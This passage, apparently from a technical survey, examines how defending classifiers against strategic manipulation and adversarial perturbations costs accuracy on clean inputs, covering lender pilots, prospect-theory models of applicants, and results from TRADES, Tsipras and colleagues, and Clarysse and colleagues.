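In these forecasts, over-defence adds very little error. The robust rule's error is only 0.3% higher than the naive rule's if people don't see the rule, and 7% lower if they do. If the hidden-rule figures represent people who don't manipulate, averaging squared errors suggests that the naive rule would be better only when more than about 96% of people left their behaviour alone. The robust rule probably loses so little because phone data contain many behaviours that carry similar information, and some are much harder to change than others. Even the survey costs, though they are poor estimates, give most of the protection. For a second outcome, a score on an intelligence test, all the forecasts lie between 4.97 and 4.99, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

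These figures don't transfer directly to a lender. The Kenyan rules predict a quantity and pay a little more for each extra action, so nobody gives up because they can't reach a threshold. The analysis includes only weeks in which participants accepted the challenge and uploaded their data. They accepted before seeing the details, which keeps the comparison between challenges fair, but people who ignore such offers would probably ignore a lender's rule too. The experiment may therefore overstate how much a whole population would manipulate.

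### Effort spent on the wrong features

People who want to manipulate a classifier may do it badly. In the user study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, participants saw a classifier's weights and had a limited budget for improving their features. Each further improvement to a feature used more of the budget, with the amount rising in steps. Participants tended to underestimate the importance of the most important feature and overestimate the importance of the least important one. This bias was stronger when there were more features or the weights were more unequal. When the weights were similar, some participants put a disproportionate amount of their budget into whichever feature started lower.

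This kind of bias can reduce how far applicants think they can raise their scores. Suppose two features have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but an applicant believes they are 0.7 and 0.3. The applicant starts with the same value for both features, so the mistake doesn't affect how they see their current score. If the cost of a change is its square, the furthest anyone thinks they can raise their score is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.68 for the true weights and 0.58 for the believed ones, so perceived reach is about 8% shorter. An applicant who could add 40 points would not try for more than about 37.

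The bias makes some applicants abstain and others overshoot slightly. To gain what they believe are 10 points, those who do try make changes worth 10.7. A lender that planned for a reach of 40 would over-defend by about three points. That error would matter in the first example of this section, where the groups are two points apart, but hardly at all in a population spread over hundreds of points.

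The study gives good reason to expect misdirected effort even when people know the rule. It is weaker evidence about how many people would abstain in real life, because participants were told to improve their features and given a budget for it.

### Simulated applicants with psychological biases

Lv and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much accuracy a classifier loses if people are less rational than it assumes. They trained logistic regressions for rational agents on six data sets, including census records (Adult), credit card defaults, spam and synthetic mobile payments, then tested the classifiers on rational agents and on agents with psychological biases. Accuracy fell from 78.5% with rational agents to 72.4% with biased agents on Adult, and from 81.6% to 73.2% on the synthetic data. It fell by 5.5 to 6.6 points on the other four data sets.

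These drops include the effects of both over-defence and under-defence, and they are not losses of accuracy on unmanipulated inputs. The comparison has no undefended classifier, so it doesn't show whether leaving the boundary alone would have been better.

The biased agents follow prospect theory, a model of how people choose under risk. An agent picks the change of features with the highest value of

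$$w(p)\,(1-r)^{\alpha}-\kappa\,w(1-p)\,r^{\beta}-\kappa\,\lambda\,c^{\beta}$$

Here *p* is the chance of acceptance that the agent expects after the change, *c* is the cost of the change, and λ is the weight on that cost. The reference point *r* is the agent's rough idea of how close they already are to acceptance, from 0 to 1. The function *w* raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. With the default settings, 5% becomes about 11% and 80% becomes about 68%. The loss-aversion factor κ, 2.25 by default, multiplies both the loss from rejection and the cost of effort. The exponents α and β are below 1, so each further gain or loss counts for less.

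The formula explains why people far from the threshold give up. Going from certain rejection to certain acceptance is worth 1 to someone who puts their own standing at 0, and 2.25 to someone who puts it at 1, because that person would feel rejection as a loss. Both weight their effort by 2.25, so only the first person finds manipulation less worthwhile than a rational agent would.

Lv and colleagues also trained classifiers to expect these biases. Against biased agents, these classifiers reached 81.5% accuracy on Adult and 85.2% on the synthetic data, 9 and 12 points more than the classifiers trained for rational agents. But the test agents came from the same model that the classifiers were trained to expect. In one run, the researchers split the test agents into three groups with a κ of 1.80, 2.00 or 2.25, while training used 2.25 throughout. The results show that knowing the form of people's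 biases helps a designer and that the exact parameters matter little, but not that real people behave this way.

There are also reasons to be cautious about some of the numbers. On three of the six data sets, the classifiers trained for biased agents were about a percentage point more accurate against rational agents than those trained for rational agents, though the difference is within the reported variation. For one setting with a mixed population, one table gives the rational classifier's accuracy on the synthetic data as 75.15% and another gives it as 73.15%.

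### Which bias matters most for over-defence

Lv and colleagues claim that reference bias matters most, because a classifier trained without it can't predict abstention. They tested this by removing one bias at a time from the model used in training. They measured wrong rejections due to excessive defence as over-defence error, and wrong acceptances due to insufficient defence as under-defence error.

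| Biases in the training model | Accuracy | Over-defence error | Under-defence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 78.92% | 5.17% | 3.22% |
| No reference bias | 77.45% | 6.28% | 4.79% |
| No probability distortion | 77.80% | 7.21% | 5.05% |
| No loss aversion | 77.72% | 6.24% | 5.29% |

Removing reference bias lowers accuracy the most, by 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points for the other two biases. But over-defence error rises most without probability distortion, by 2.0 points. It rises by only 1.1 points without reference bias, about the same as without loss aversion. In versions with a single bias, over-defence error is 7.1% with loss aversion and 9.1% with reference bias. Lv and colleagues' own measurements therefore do not support their explanation of why reference bias is important.

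The two error measures also account for less than half of the full model's mistakes (8.4 of 21.1 points). Of the three reduced versions, the one without reference bias has the lowest accuracy but also the lowest sum of the two errors, so its lower accuracy must come mostly from mistakes that neither measure includes.

### The test on recorded human behaviour

An appendix uses people's responses from the user study by Ebrahimi and colleagues instead of simulated agents. In a hiring task, the classifier trained for biased agents was 79.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for the one trained for rational agents. In a medical task, the figures were 78.3% and 71.9%. The biased model also predicted people's changes better. The average distance between predicted and actual features was 0.148 for hiring and 0.181 for medicine, compared with 0.297 and 0.267 for the rational model.

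This is Lv and colleagues' best evidence that the rational model describes people badly, but they give no sample sizes or margins of error for these comparisons. The participants were also responding to the classifiers in the original study, so the test can't show how people would have reacted to a new one.

Lv and colleagues fit the parameters by listing a limited number of changes each person might have made and choosing the values that make the observed changes most probable. The fitted κ was 2.18 for hiring and 2.25 for medicine, close to the default. In simulated populations based on Adult, the fitted κ fell only from 2.20 to 2.05 when the share of rational agents rose from 20% to 60%, although κ is 1 for a rational agent. A designer therefore can't infer the mix of a population from a single fitted κ, and has to directly measure the share who abstain.

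### Clean accuracy of a non-linear classifier

All these classifiers are linear. Training a non-linear classifier against strategic responses is harder because no formula gives a person's best response. In *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) search for this response numerically and repeatedly retrain the classifier on the resulting features.

With ordinary training on Give Me Some Credit, a public data set about borrowers in financial distress, a small neural network was 73.6% accurate on clean inputs and 50.0% accurate under manipulation. Strategic training lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 11.1 points, to 62.5%, and raised accuracy under manipulation by 4.3 points, to 54.3%. If everyone either submits clean inputs or manipulates them, the strategically trained network is more accurate overall only when fewer than about 28% submit clean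 inputs. Strategic training also raised the share of people who could gain acceptance by manipulating, from 61% to 70%.

The estimated break-even point is 96% honest people for the Kenyan forecasts and 28% for this network. Both estimates are rough, but they are too far apart to support a general rule about the share of honest people at which a defence breaks even. A designer has to measure both error curves and the amount of manipulation in the specific population.

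### A pilot before deployment

A lender can estimate the share and reach of manipulation in a pilot. It records each participant's score before they know the rule, then assigns them a random threshold and offers a reward for reaching it. Because the thresholds are random, people with the same true score face different distances to their thresholds, so the lender can separate the effect of distance from differences between strong and weak applicants.

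The lender then calculates what share of participants got across from each distance. In this invented example, 100 participants start in each band.

| Points below the threshold | Share who got across |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 60% |
| 11–20 | 45% |
| 21–30 | 30% |
| 31–40 | 15% |
| 41–50 | 0% |

Someone who can add 25 points can cross the threshold from up to 25 points below it, so the share who cross from a given distance is the share who can add at least that many points. Multiplying the sum of these shares by the width of the bands gives the average number of points people add, counting those who do nothing as zero: 10 × (0.60 + 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15), or 15 points. For short moves in a smooth population, this average is roughly the best increase in the threshold, so the lender should raise it from 600 to about 615. With 400 participants in the first four bands, the 95% interval for the average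 is about 13 to 17 points.

The lender should not base the threshold on the number of points that participants actually added. The average in the first four bands is only about 6, because someone who is 5 points short has no reason to add more than 5. A threshold of 606, based on that average, would be too low to defend against manipulation.

At most about 40% of the participants are honest in this example, since 60% crossed the threshold from the nearest band. Some of the 40% may have tried to cross and failed. The lender doesn't need to separate them from the honest participants to set the threshold, because it would refuse both. It does need to know whether qualified people cross as often as unqualified ones. If it can establish who is qualified, for instance from past loans, it should calculate the share who cross in each group and use those shares to compare the error at several thresholds.

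The pilot should match the conditions of the real decision. Participants should see the rule if applicants will see it, and they should have as much time to respond. Few lenders can offer a prize worth as much as a loan, but they can vary the prize, as Björkegren and colleagues varied their payments. If the number of people who cross the decision boundary is still rising at the largest prize, the estimate from that prize is probably too low. Lenders should also repeat the calculation, counting people who declined to take part as people who do not manipulate, to get a range.

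If the lender later changes the weights in its score, it can recalculate reach from the cost of changing each feature. With quadratic costs of the Kenyan kind, a person who values acceptance at *V* can add at most

$$\sqrt{2V\sum_k \theta_k^2/c_k}$$

points, where θₖ is the weight of feature *k* and *c*ₖ its cost coefficient. If texts sent and calls made had equal weights, texts would contribute 93% of the sum, so nearly all the precision should go into measuring the cost of texts.

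An institution that already uses a rule can't observe how people would behave without it, but Björkegren and colleagues show how to estimate the costs of manipulation and unmanipulated behaviour together, provided that the incentives for each behaviour vary at random. The method can also work with one observation per person, such as when people apply only once. When the researchers repeatedly drew a single week of data for each participant, the average cost estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with those from the full data. This shows little bias on average, but any single draw gives less precise estimates, and the estimate of how skill affects manipulation varied widely between draws.

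## Adversarial training against worst-case perturbations

The designer of an image classifier rarely has a sample of attackers to study, whereas a lender can run a pilot to see how applicants respond to its rule. Adversarial training therefore prepares the classifier for the worst perturbation of every input within a radius *r*, instead of forecasting how attackers will behave. How much this reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs depends on the data, and for some populations no training method can avoid the loss.

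### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the robust error of a classifier *f* as a sum:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

*R*_nat is the natural error, another name for clean error, and *R*_bdy is the boundary error, which comes from inputs that *f* labels correctly but that a perturbation can make it mislabel. No input counts towards both, because *f* labels each unperturbed input either wrongly or correctly.

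Ordinary training minimises only the first term. Adversarial training minimises the sum, so it accepts more clean error whenever boundary error falls by a larger amount. (TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues derive from the split, lets the designer weight the two terms.)

In their example, aiming for accuracy on clean inputs and aiming for robustness lead to different classifiers. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in stripes of width *r* that alternate between all negative and all positive. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but every input is within *r* of a neighbouring stripe, so an adversary who can move inputs by up to *r* can change every answer. A classifier that labels everything positive is wrong on half the inputs, but no perturbation changes its answers.

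| | Follows the stripes | Always positive |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

If nobody attacks, the defended classifier loses 50 points of accuracy. If only some inputs are attacked, the striped classifier's error equals the share attacked, so the constant classifier is better only when that share is more than half.

A weakness of the example is that robust error counts some correct answers as mistakes. When a perturbation moves an input into a stripe where the other label is true, the striped classifier gives the correct label for the new position, but robust error still uses the original input's label. Keeping the original label is reasonable for a photograph of a cat with a few altered pixels, which still shows a cat. But if the perturbation radius is large enough to change what a picture shows, robust error penalises correct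 answers, and a designer who minimises it gives up accuracy to prevent them.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) builds on an earlier proof that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added "nonlocal total variation" term, which in effect penalizes the classifier for data near its boundary. A constant classifier incurs no penalty because it has no boundary. The paper measures accuracy by where the boundary lies. For over-defence, the number of misclassified inputs matters more, because moving the boundary through a region with no data changes no decisions.

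The same paper reports Nakkiran's objection that accuracy falls because the family of classifiers is too simple to include one that is both accurate and robust. In the next example, a richer family would not prevent the loss.

### One dependable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a population in which the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One dependable feature equals *y* with probability *q*, say 0.95, and −*y* otherwise. Each of *d* weak features is normally distributed with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

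Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for clean inputs will rely on this average.

An adversary who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature towards the wrong label. This moves the mean from η*y* to −η*y*, and the average is then correct only 0.13% of the time. The dependable feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Switching from the average to this classifier lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points and raises accuracy under attack by 94.9 points, so it increases overall accuracy if more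 than about 5% of inputs are attacked.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this trade-off. Let *u* be a classifier's clean error rate when the dependable feature is right, and *v* the rate when that feature is wrong. The classifier's overall clean error rate is *qu* + (1 − *q*)*v*.

Consider an attacked input with label +1 whose dependable feature is right. Its weak features now look like those of label −1. The classifier can't distinguish it from a clean input with label −1 whose dependable feature is wrong. On such clean inputs the classifier wrongly answers +1 at the rate *v*, and for the attacked input +1 is the correct answer. Its accuracy on these attacked inputs is therefore *v*. By the same argument, its accuracy is *u* on attacked inputs whose dependable feature is wrong. (If the rates differ between the two labels, *u* and *v* are averages.) Accuracy under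 this attack is

$$qv+(1-q)u\;\le\;\frac{q}{1-q}\,\big[qu+(1-q)v\big]$$

The *v* terms are equal on both sides, and the *u* term is at least as large on the right as on the left because *q* is at least one half. Robust accuracy is therefore at most *q*/(1 − *q*) times clean error. When *q* is 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 1% clean error can be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs, and one with 4% clean error on at most 76%. At 5% clean error the bound is 95%, which a classifier achieves by using only the dependable feature.

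The proof depends only on the population distribution, so neither more data nor a larger network would remove the trade-off. This answers Nakkiran's objection for this population, but not for photographs. The next section considers whether real images force the trade-off. A 2026 monograph, *From Approximation to Emergence*, still gives the result as the standard example of the trade-off.

The perturbation radius *r* used in training determines which features a defended classifier can use. In a linear classifier, a feature with weight *w* increases the margin by *w* times its average correlation with the label, but an adversary can reduce the margin by *w* times *r*. Tsipras and colleagues explain that a feature is therefore useful, roughly, only if its correlation is at least *r*. With a radius of 0.01, the average of the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time under attack, more often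 than the dependable feature. A designer who trains for a radius of 0.06 when attackers can manage only 0.01 therefore discards features that would still have been useful under attack.

They found the same pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised accuracy under attack from 13.7% to 76.1%. (The printed test figures for the defended classifier can't both be right, because its accuracy is higher under attack, at 74.65%, than on clean images, at 70.05%.)

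For neural networks on CIFAR-10, they report accuracy at several radii. In the table, the radius is the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of inputs that must be attacked at the full radius before the defended network makes fewer mistakes than the undefended one.

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, undefended | Accuracy under attack, defended | Break-even share |
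|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% | 4% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% | 9% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% | 23% |

Each time the radius doubles, the loss of clean accuracy slightly more than doubles, from 2.6 to 5.7 to 12.6 points. Protection also shrinks, so the break-even share rises faster than the loss. When half the images in each training batch were clean, the network trained for a radius of 8 regained 5.2 points of clean accuracy but lost 4.4 points of accuracy under attack.

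Training with a small perturbation radius does not necessarily reduce clean accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, training with a radius of 0.1 left clean accuracy at about 99.3%, while a radius of 0.3 reduced it to 97.4%.

### Unequal classes and a moved threshold

In the population of Tsipras and colleagues, the defence changes which features the classifier uses, but with a single feature it can change only the threshold. The two-Gaussian population again has means of 1 and −1, but the positive and negative classes now have shares π₊ and π₋.

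At threshold *t*, a positive input is safe from an adversary with radius *r* only if its true score is at least *t* + *r*, and a negative one only if its score is below *t* − *r*. These are the errors that an ordinary classifier would make if the class means were 1 − *r* and −(1 − *r*). For two normal distributions with means *m* and −*m* and standard deviation 1, the two classes are equally likely at the score *x* where 2*mx* + ln(π₊/π₋) = 0. Replacing *m* with 1 − *r* gives the most robust threshold:

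$$t_r=-\frac{\ln(\pi_+/\pi_-)}{2(1-r)},\qquad 0\le r<1$$

If the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the threshold stays at 0 for every radius. Otherwise, the defence moves the threshold further in the direction the imbalance has already shifted it. The table shows the result when 80% of inputs are positive.

| Radius | Threshold | Clean error | Error on positives | Error on negatives | Robust error |
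|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | 11.2% | 4.5% | 38% | 11.2% |
| 0.25 | −0.92 | 11.6% | 2.7% | 47% | 15.1% |
| 0.5 | −1.39 | 13.7% | 0.9% | 65% | 18.6% |
| 0.75 | −2.77 | 19.2% | below 0.1% | 96% | 20.0% |

At a radius of 0.5, clean error rises by only 2.5 points, but minority-class error rises from 38% to 65%. Reporting only overall accuracy would hide most of this change. At 0.75, the classifier misclassifies nearly all of the minority class, and its robust error is about the same as that of a rule that labels every input positive.

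The threshold moves because the attack changes which inputs are affected by a small shift in it. If it stays at −0.69 under an attack of radius 0.5, lowering it slightly corrects the classification of attacked positives with true scores just below −0.19, but misclassifies attacked negatives with true scores just below −1.19. There are exactly twice as many of these positives as negatives.

In this example, the undefended threshold has an error of 20.8% under attack, and moving it to −1.39 reduces this by only 2.2 percentage points. Of these two thresholds, the defended one has the lower overall error only when more than about 53% of inputs are attacked.

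Adversarial training also moves the threshold in the wrong direction for a lender whose applicants inflate their scores. If all applicants can add 0.5, the best threshold is −0.19, with an error of 11.2%. Leaving the threshold at −0.69 gives 12.7%, and the adversarially trained threshold of −1.39 gives 16.4%. When most applicants are qualified, a worst-case defence makes the lender more lenient, so the lender would do worse than with no defence.

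Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that the threshold rule is optimal among all classifiers, in any number of dimensions, provided that the noise is the same in every direction. For class means μ and −μ and perturbations of length up to *r*, with *r* below ‖μ‖, the most robust classifier answers positive when

$$x^\top\mu\,\Big(1-\frac{r}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\Big)\;\ge\;\frac12\ln\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}$$

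With a single feature and μ = 1, this is the threshold derived above. The example they plot, with 20% positives and a radius of 0.5, mirrors the third row of the table, so its threshold rises from 0.69 to 1.39.

Their proof relies on the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when enlarged by *r* on every side. Replacing any classifier's error regions with half-spaces therefore does not increase clean or robust error. A deep network trained on unlimited data would face the same trade-off in this population.

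With three classes, the defence can produce a classifier that never predicts one of them. Dobriban and colleagues place three normal distributions side by side, with class shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. The most accurate classifier assigns an interval to the middle class, but a classifier that never predicts this class has a lower robust error, even though it misclassifies every clean input from the class. They also show that a small change in the problem's parameters can abruptly change the best three-class rule, which doesn't happen with two classes. Clean accuracy may therefore fall suddenly even if a designer raises the perturbation radius in small steps.

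Simple models can also make over-defence look harmless. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, trained a linear classifier on the balanced two-Gaussian population, where the highest possible accuracy is 84.13%. Its clean accuracy was 84.12% with a perturbation radius of 0 and 84.06% with a radius of 20, although the class means are only 2 apart. Hayes found that the clean accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10 did depend on the radius. The linear classifier has no constant term, so its boundary is fixed at zero and its accuracy depends only on the sign of a single weight. Training raises this weight in larger steps when it is negative than it lowers it when it is positive, so the weight is positive most of the time. Because the boundary can't move, the result is little evidence of how much accuracy is lost when one does.

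### Directions that can be defended without loss

Equal class sizes protect clean accuracy only if the noise is the same in all directions. Suppose two equally common classes differ in two features. The first feature has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1. The second has class means of ±0.3 but a standard deviation of 0.1, so it predicts the class better on clean inputs. The most accurate classifier gives the second feature 30 times the weight of the first and has a clean error of 0.1%.

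An adversary that can move inputs by 0.4 makes this classifier wrong 74% of the time, because 0.4 is more than the second feature's distance from zero. The most robust linear classifier gives the two features nearly equal weight. Its error is 23% under attack and 9.4% on clean inputs. Its boundary still passes through the midpoint between the classes, but it has rotated away from the small, precise feature.

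*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for simplified networks that infer a classification task from examples in their input. If the class signal has two or more latent dimensions, adversarial training with a positive radius leaves a constant excess error on clean inputs, even with unlimited data. If the signal has only one dimension, there is no excess error, because training can rescale the classifier's weight but cannot rotate it.

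Tanner and colleagues show that the loss of clean accuracy depends on the angle between the trained classifier and the true one, measured in units that account for how widely each feature varies. In their model, a linear rule determines the labels, with or without noise. Without noise, clean error is the angle divided by 180 degrees, so a rotation of 18 degrees lowers accuracy by 10 points and one of 9 degrees lowers it by 5. When the labels are so noisy that even the true rule is wrong a quarter of the time, the same rotations lower accuracy by only about 1.5 and 0.4 points. The loss is proportional to the rotation without noise and roughly to its square with this much noise, as it was for a shifted threshold.

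If an attack concentrates on features that are irrelevant to the task, a strong defence can reduce the boundary error to zero. The classifier stops using those features, and robust error falls to the level of clean error. If the attack targets informative features, the classifier cannot drop them without losing accuracy. Tanner and colleagues find that this case has a single best training radius, beyond which robust error rises again. The designer has to locate it by testing several radii.

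In their model, adversarial training achieves nothing when data is plentiful and all features vary equally and are equally easy for an attacker to change. Clean and robust error then approach values that do not depend on the training radius, because the classifier has no sturdier features to switch to. If the features do differ, protecting the fragile ones more strongly raises clean error and lowers boundary error, so robust error can rise or fall.

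### Adversarial training that raises robust error

*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) shows that the harm from over-defence can outweigh the protection gained. With few training examples, adversarial training can increase clean error by more than it reduces vulnerability, so the classifier makes more mistakes even under the attack it was trained for.

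Their population has one signal feature, equal to *m* for the positive class and −*m* for the negative class. All other features are noise with standard deviation σ. A classifier that uses only the sign of the signal makes no mistakes and withstands any perturbation smaller than *m*, so the population doesn't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The attack is "directed", meaning that it applies the whole perturbation to the signal. A mask that covers part of the object in a photograph is a comparable attack.

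The designer has *n* examples with *d* features each, and *n* is smaller than *d* − 1, so the noise alone is enough to separate the training examples perfectly. The widest margin the noise allows, γ, is about σ√(*d*/*n*). A maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example, weights the signal and the noise in the ratio *m* to γ. Training against a directed attack with radius *r*_train reduces every example's signal from *m* to *m* − *r*_train and leaves the noise unchanged. The ratio becomes *m* − *r*_train to γ, so the defended classifier relies less on the only feature that carries information.

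Under a test attack with radius *r*_test, its error is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(m-r_{\text{train}})(m-r_{\text{test}})}{\sigma\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. The error rises with the training radius for every test radius below *m*, including zero. The formula is also symmetric in the two radii. If they are equal, the defended classifier's clean error is the same as the undefended classifier's error under attack. The defence causes, with no attacker present, exactly as many mistakes as the attack would have caused without a defence.

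The table shows the formula's results for 10,000 features with *m* = 6, σ = 1 and a radius of 4.5 in both training and testing, with γ taken as exactly σ√((*d* − 1)/*n*).

| Examples | Training | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 12.7% | 26.1% | 38.8% |
| 10 | Adversarial | 38.8% | 8.4% | 47.2% |
| 100 | Ordinary | below 0.1% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| 100 | Adversarial | 18.4% | 22.7% | 41.1% |

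With 10 examples, adversarial training reduces boundary error by 17.7 points but adds 26.1 points of clean error, so robust error rises by 8.4 points. With 100 examples, both boundary error and clean error rise. Clarysse and colleagues describe the effect in terms of susceptibility, the share of inputs whose answer the attack can change, whether or not that answer was right. With 10 examples, susceptibility falls from 36.5% to 16.2%, and this drop of 20.3 points is also smaller than the rise in clean error.

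The experiments used photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. One attack darkened or brightened the bird and left the background alone. With 20 training images, adversarial training slightly lowered susceptibility but raised clean error by more, so robust error increased. It continued to increase robust error up to about 200 images, and reduced it with more. For an attack that blurred the bird, adversarial training did harm with 20 images but helped with 50. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, training against black masks of 2 × 2 pixels also increased robust error. A stronger training attack normally gives better protection, but searching more thoroughly for the most damaging mask during training made the result worse. Stopping training early didn't remove the problem.

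When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, so a small training set isn't enough to cause this failure. Their perturbations made small changes across the whole image, which taught the network to ignore variation that doesn't affect the label, whereas a directed attack removes evidence relevant to the label.

More data may not help if the added examples have a weak class signal. In the theoretical model of *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), hard examples have a signal smaller than the perturbation radius. Adding more of them to the training set raises clean accuracy on hard test inputs but lowers robust accuracy on those inputs. On test inputs whose signal exceeds the radius, it lowers both clean and robust accuracy.

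## Finding why clean accuracy fell and choosing the remedy

Adversarial training still lowers the clean accuracy of small image networks by about ten points. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared their training method with eleven others on CIFAR-10, for perturbations of up to 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Their network labelled 82.8% of clean images correctly, and 51.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Adversarial training combined with weight averaging, a technique from 2018, gives 83.5% and 49.9%. For networks of this size, accuracy under attack has therefore risen by less than two points since then, and clean accuracy has not improved. Undefended networks labelled 92% to 93% of clean images correctly in experiments by Tsipras and colleagues and by Ehrenberg and colleagues.

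The loss of clean accuracy can be smaller for large networks trained on more data. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists the most robust networks that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had verified by then. The table compares them with strong undefended networks, whose accuracy AutoAttack reduces to 0%. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has larger photographs.

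| Data set | Undefended, clean | Defended, clean | Gap in points | Defended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 5.2 | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.4% | 75.2% | 16.2 | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 | 59.6% |

These gaps are only a rough measure of over-defence, because the two networks in each row differ in architecture and training data. To measure how much clean accuracy a particular network loses to the defence, a designer can train the same architecture on the same data with and without it. The remedy depends on what caused the loss of accuracy.

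### Classes that overlap at the chosen radius

If two images of different classes are less than twice the radius apart, some third image is within the radius of both. A classifier can give this third image only one answer, so it can't be correct and robust on both of the others. When such pairs are common in the population, as in the one Tsipras and colleagues describe, protection itself causes the loss of clean accuracy. The designer can then only choose a smaller radius or decide how much clean accuracy to give up.

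TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, makes this decision explicit. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le r}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

where *f*(*X*) is a score whose sign is the classifier's answer, *Y* is the label (+1 or −1), and φ is a loss that falls as its argument rises. The first term is low when the answer on the clean image is correct. The second is low when no perturbation *X*′ within the radius moves the score towards the opposite answer. It compares the perturbed image with the classifier's own answer for the clean one and doesn't use the label, so the two terms correspond to clean error and boundary error.

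The parameter λ sets the balance between clean accuracy and stability. If λ is very large, the second term is nearly constant and training optimises only clean accuracy. If λ is close to zero, stability dominates, and in the striped example of Zhang and colleagues the solution approaches a classifier that labels every input "positive". Most implementations instead multiply the second term by a weight β. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, and the usual setting for robustness is 6.

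In experiments by Wang and colleagues, TRADES reduced clean accuracy more than plain adversarial training did and added little protection. With a small network on CIFAR-10, TRADES correctly classified 79.7% of clean images and 47.6% of attacked images, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for plain adversarial training. TRADES therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers perturb more than about 79% of inputs. For a larger network, the threshold is 70%.

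A designer who expects fewer attacks should lower β. The designer can choose β by training a network at each of several values and picking the value that gives the lowest average error. This average weights clean error by the expected share of clean inputs and error under attack by the expected share of attacked inputs, as when choosing a threshold for a mixed population.

### What the distance between image classes proves

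Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that standard image benchmarks do not force this choice. They found that in CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel, while attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.031. A classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest training image would therefore be correct on all these images and on every permitted perturbation of them. Yang and colleagues attribute the observed loss of accuracy to training methods that don't make networks smooth enough or that generalise badly to new images.

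The measurement rules out collisions between the benchmark's own images, but it doesn't prove that a network can learn to be accurate and robust on new ones. The nearest-image classifier labels its stored images perfectly but is often wrong on others, so its existence is little evidence of what training can achieve.

Separation in a sample also doesn't rule out overlap in the population, because in high dimensions examples are far apart in some feature almost regardless of whether their classes overlap. In the population defined by Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features, every pair of examples in a sample of 50,000 will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The radius is only 0.06, so the sample easily passes the distance test. Yet every classifier on this population has to trade clean accuracy against robustness.

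A more informative test is to train at several radii and with several amounts of data. If the loss of clean accuracy grows with the radius and hardly shrinks with more data, overlap is a plausible cause.

### Too few training examples

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) note that people recognise slightly perturbed photographs, which shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. They also doubt that neural networks are too simple to match human performance, since these networks can fit even random labels. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. They think this suggests that the gap would vanish with unlimited data, although a trend over the available sample sizes can't establish that.

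In their main example, the learner fits a cubic spline, a smooth curve through given points, to a few training points on a staircase. Ordinary training produces a straight line that follows the staircase's overall slope and is never far off. The designer then adds perturbed copies of the training points. Each copy keeps the original's value, which is still correct because the steps are flat. The curve now has to be flat around each training point. The smoothest curve that does this is badly wrong in the tails, where inputs are rare, so adding correctly labelled perturbed points makes predictions on clean inputs worse.

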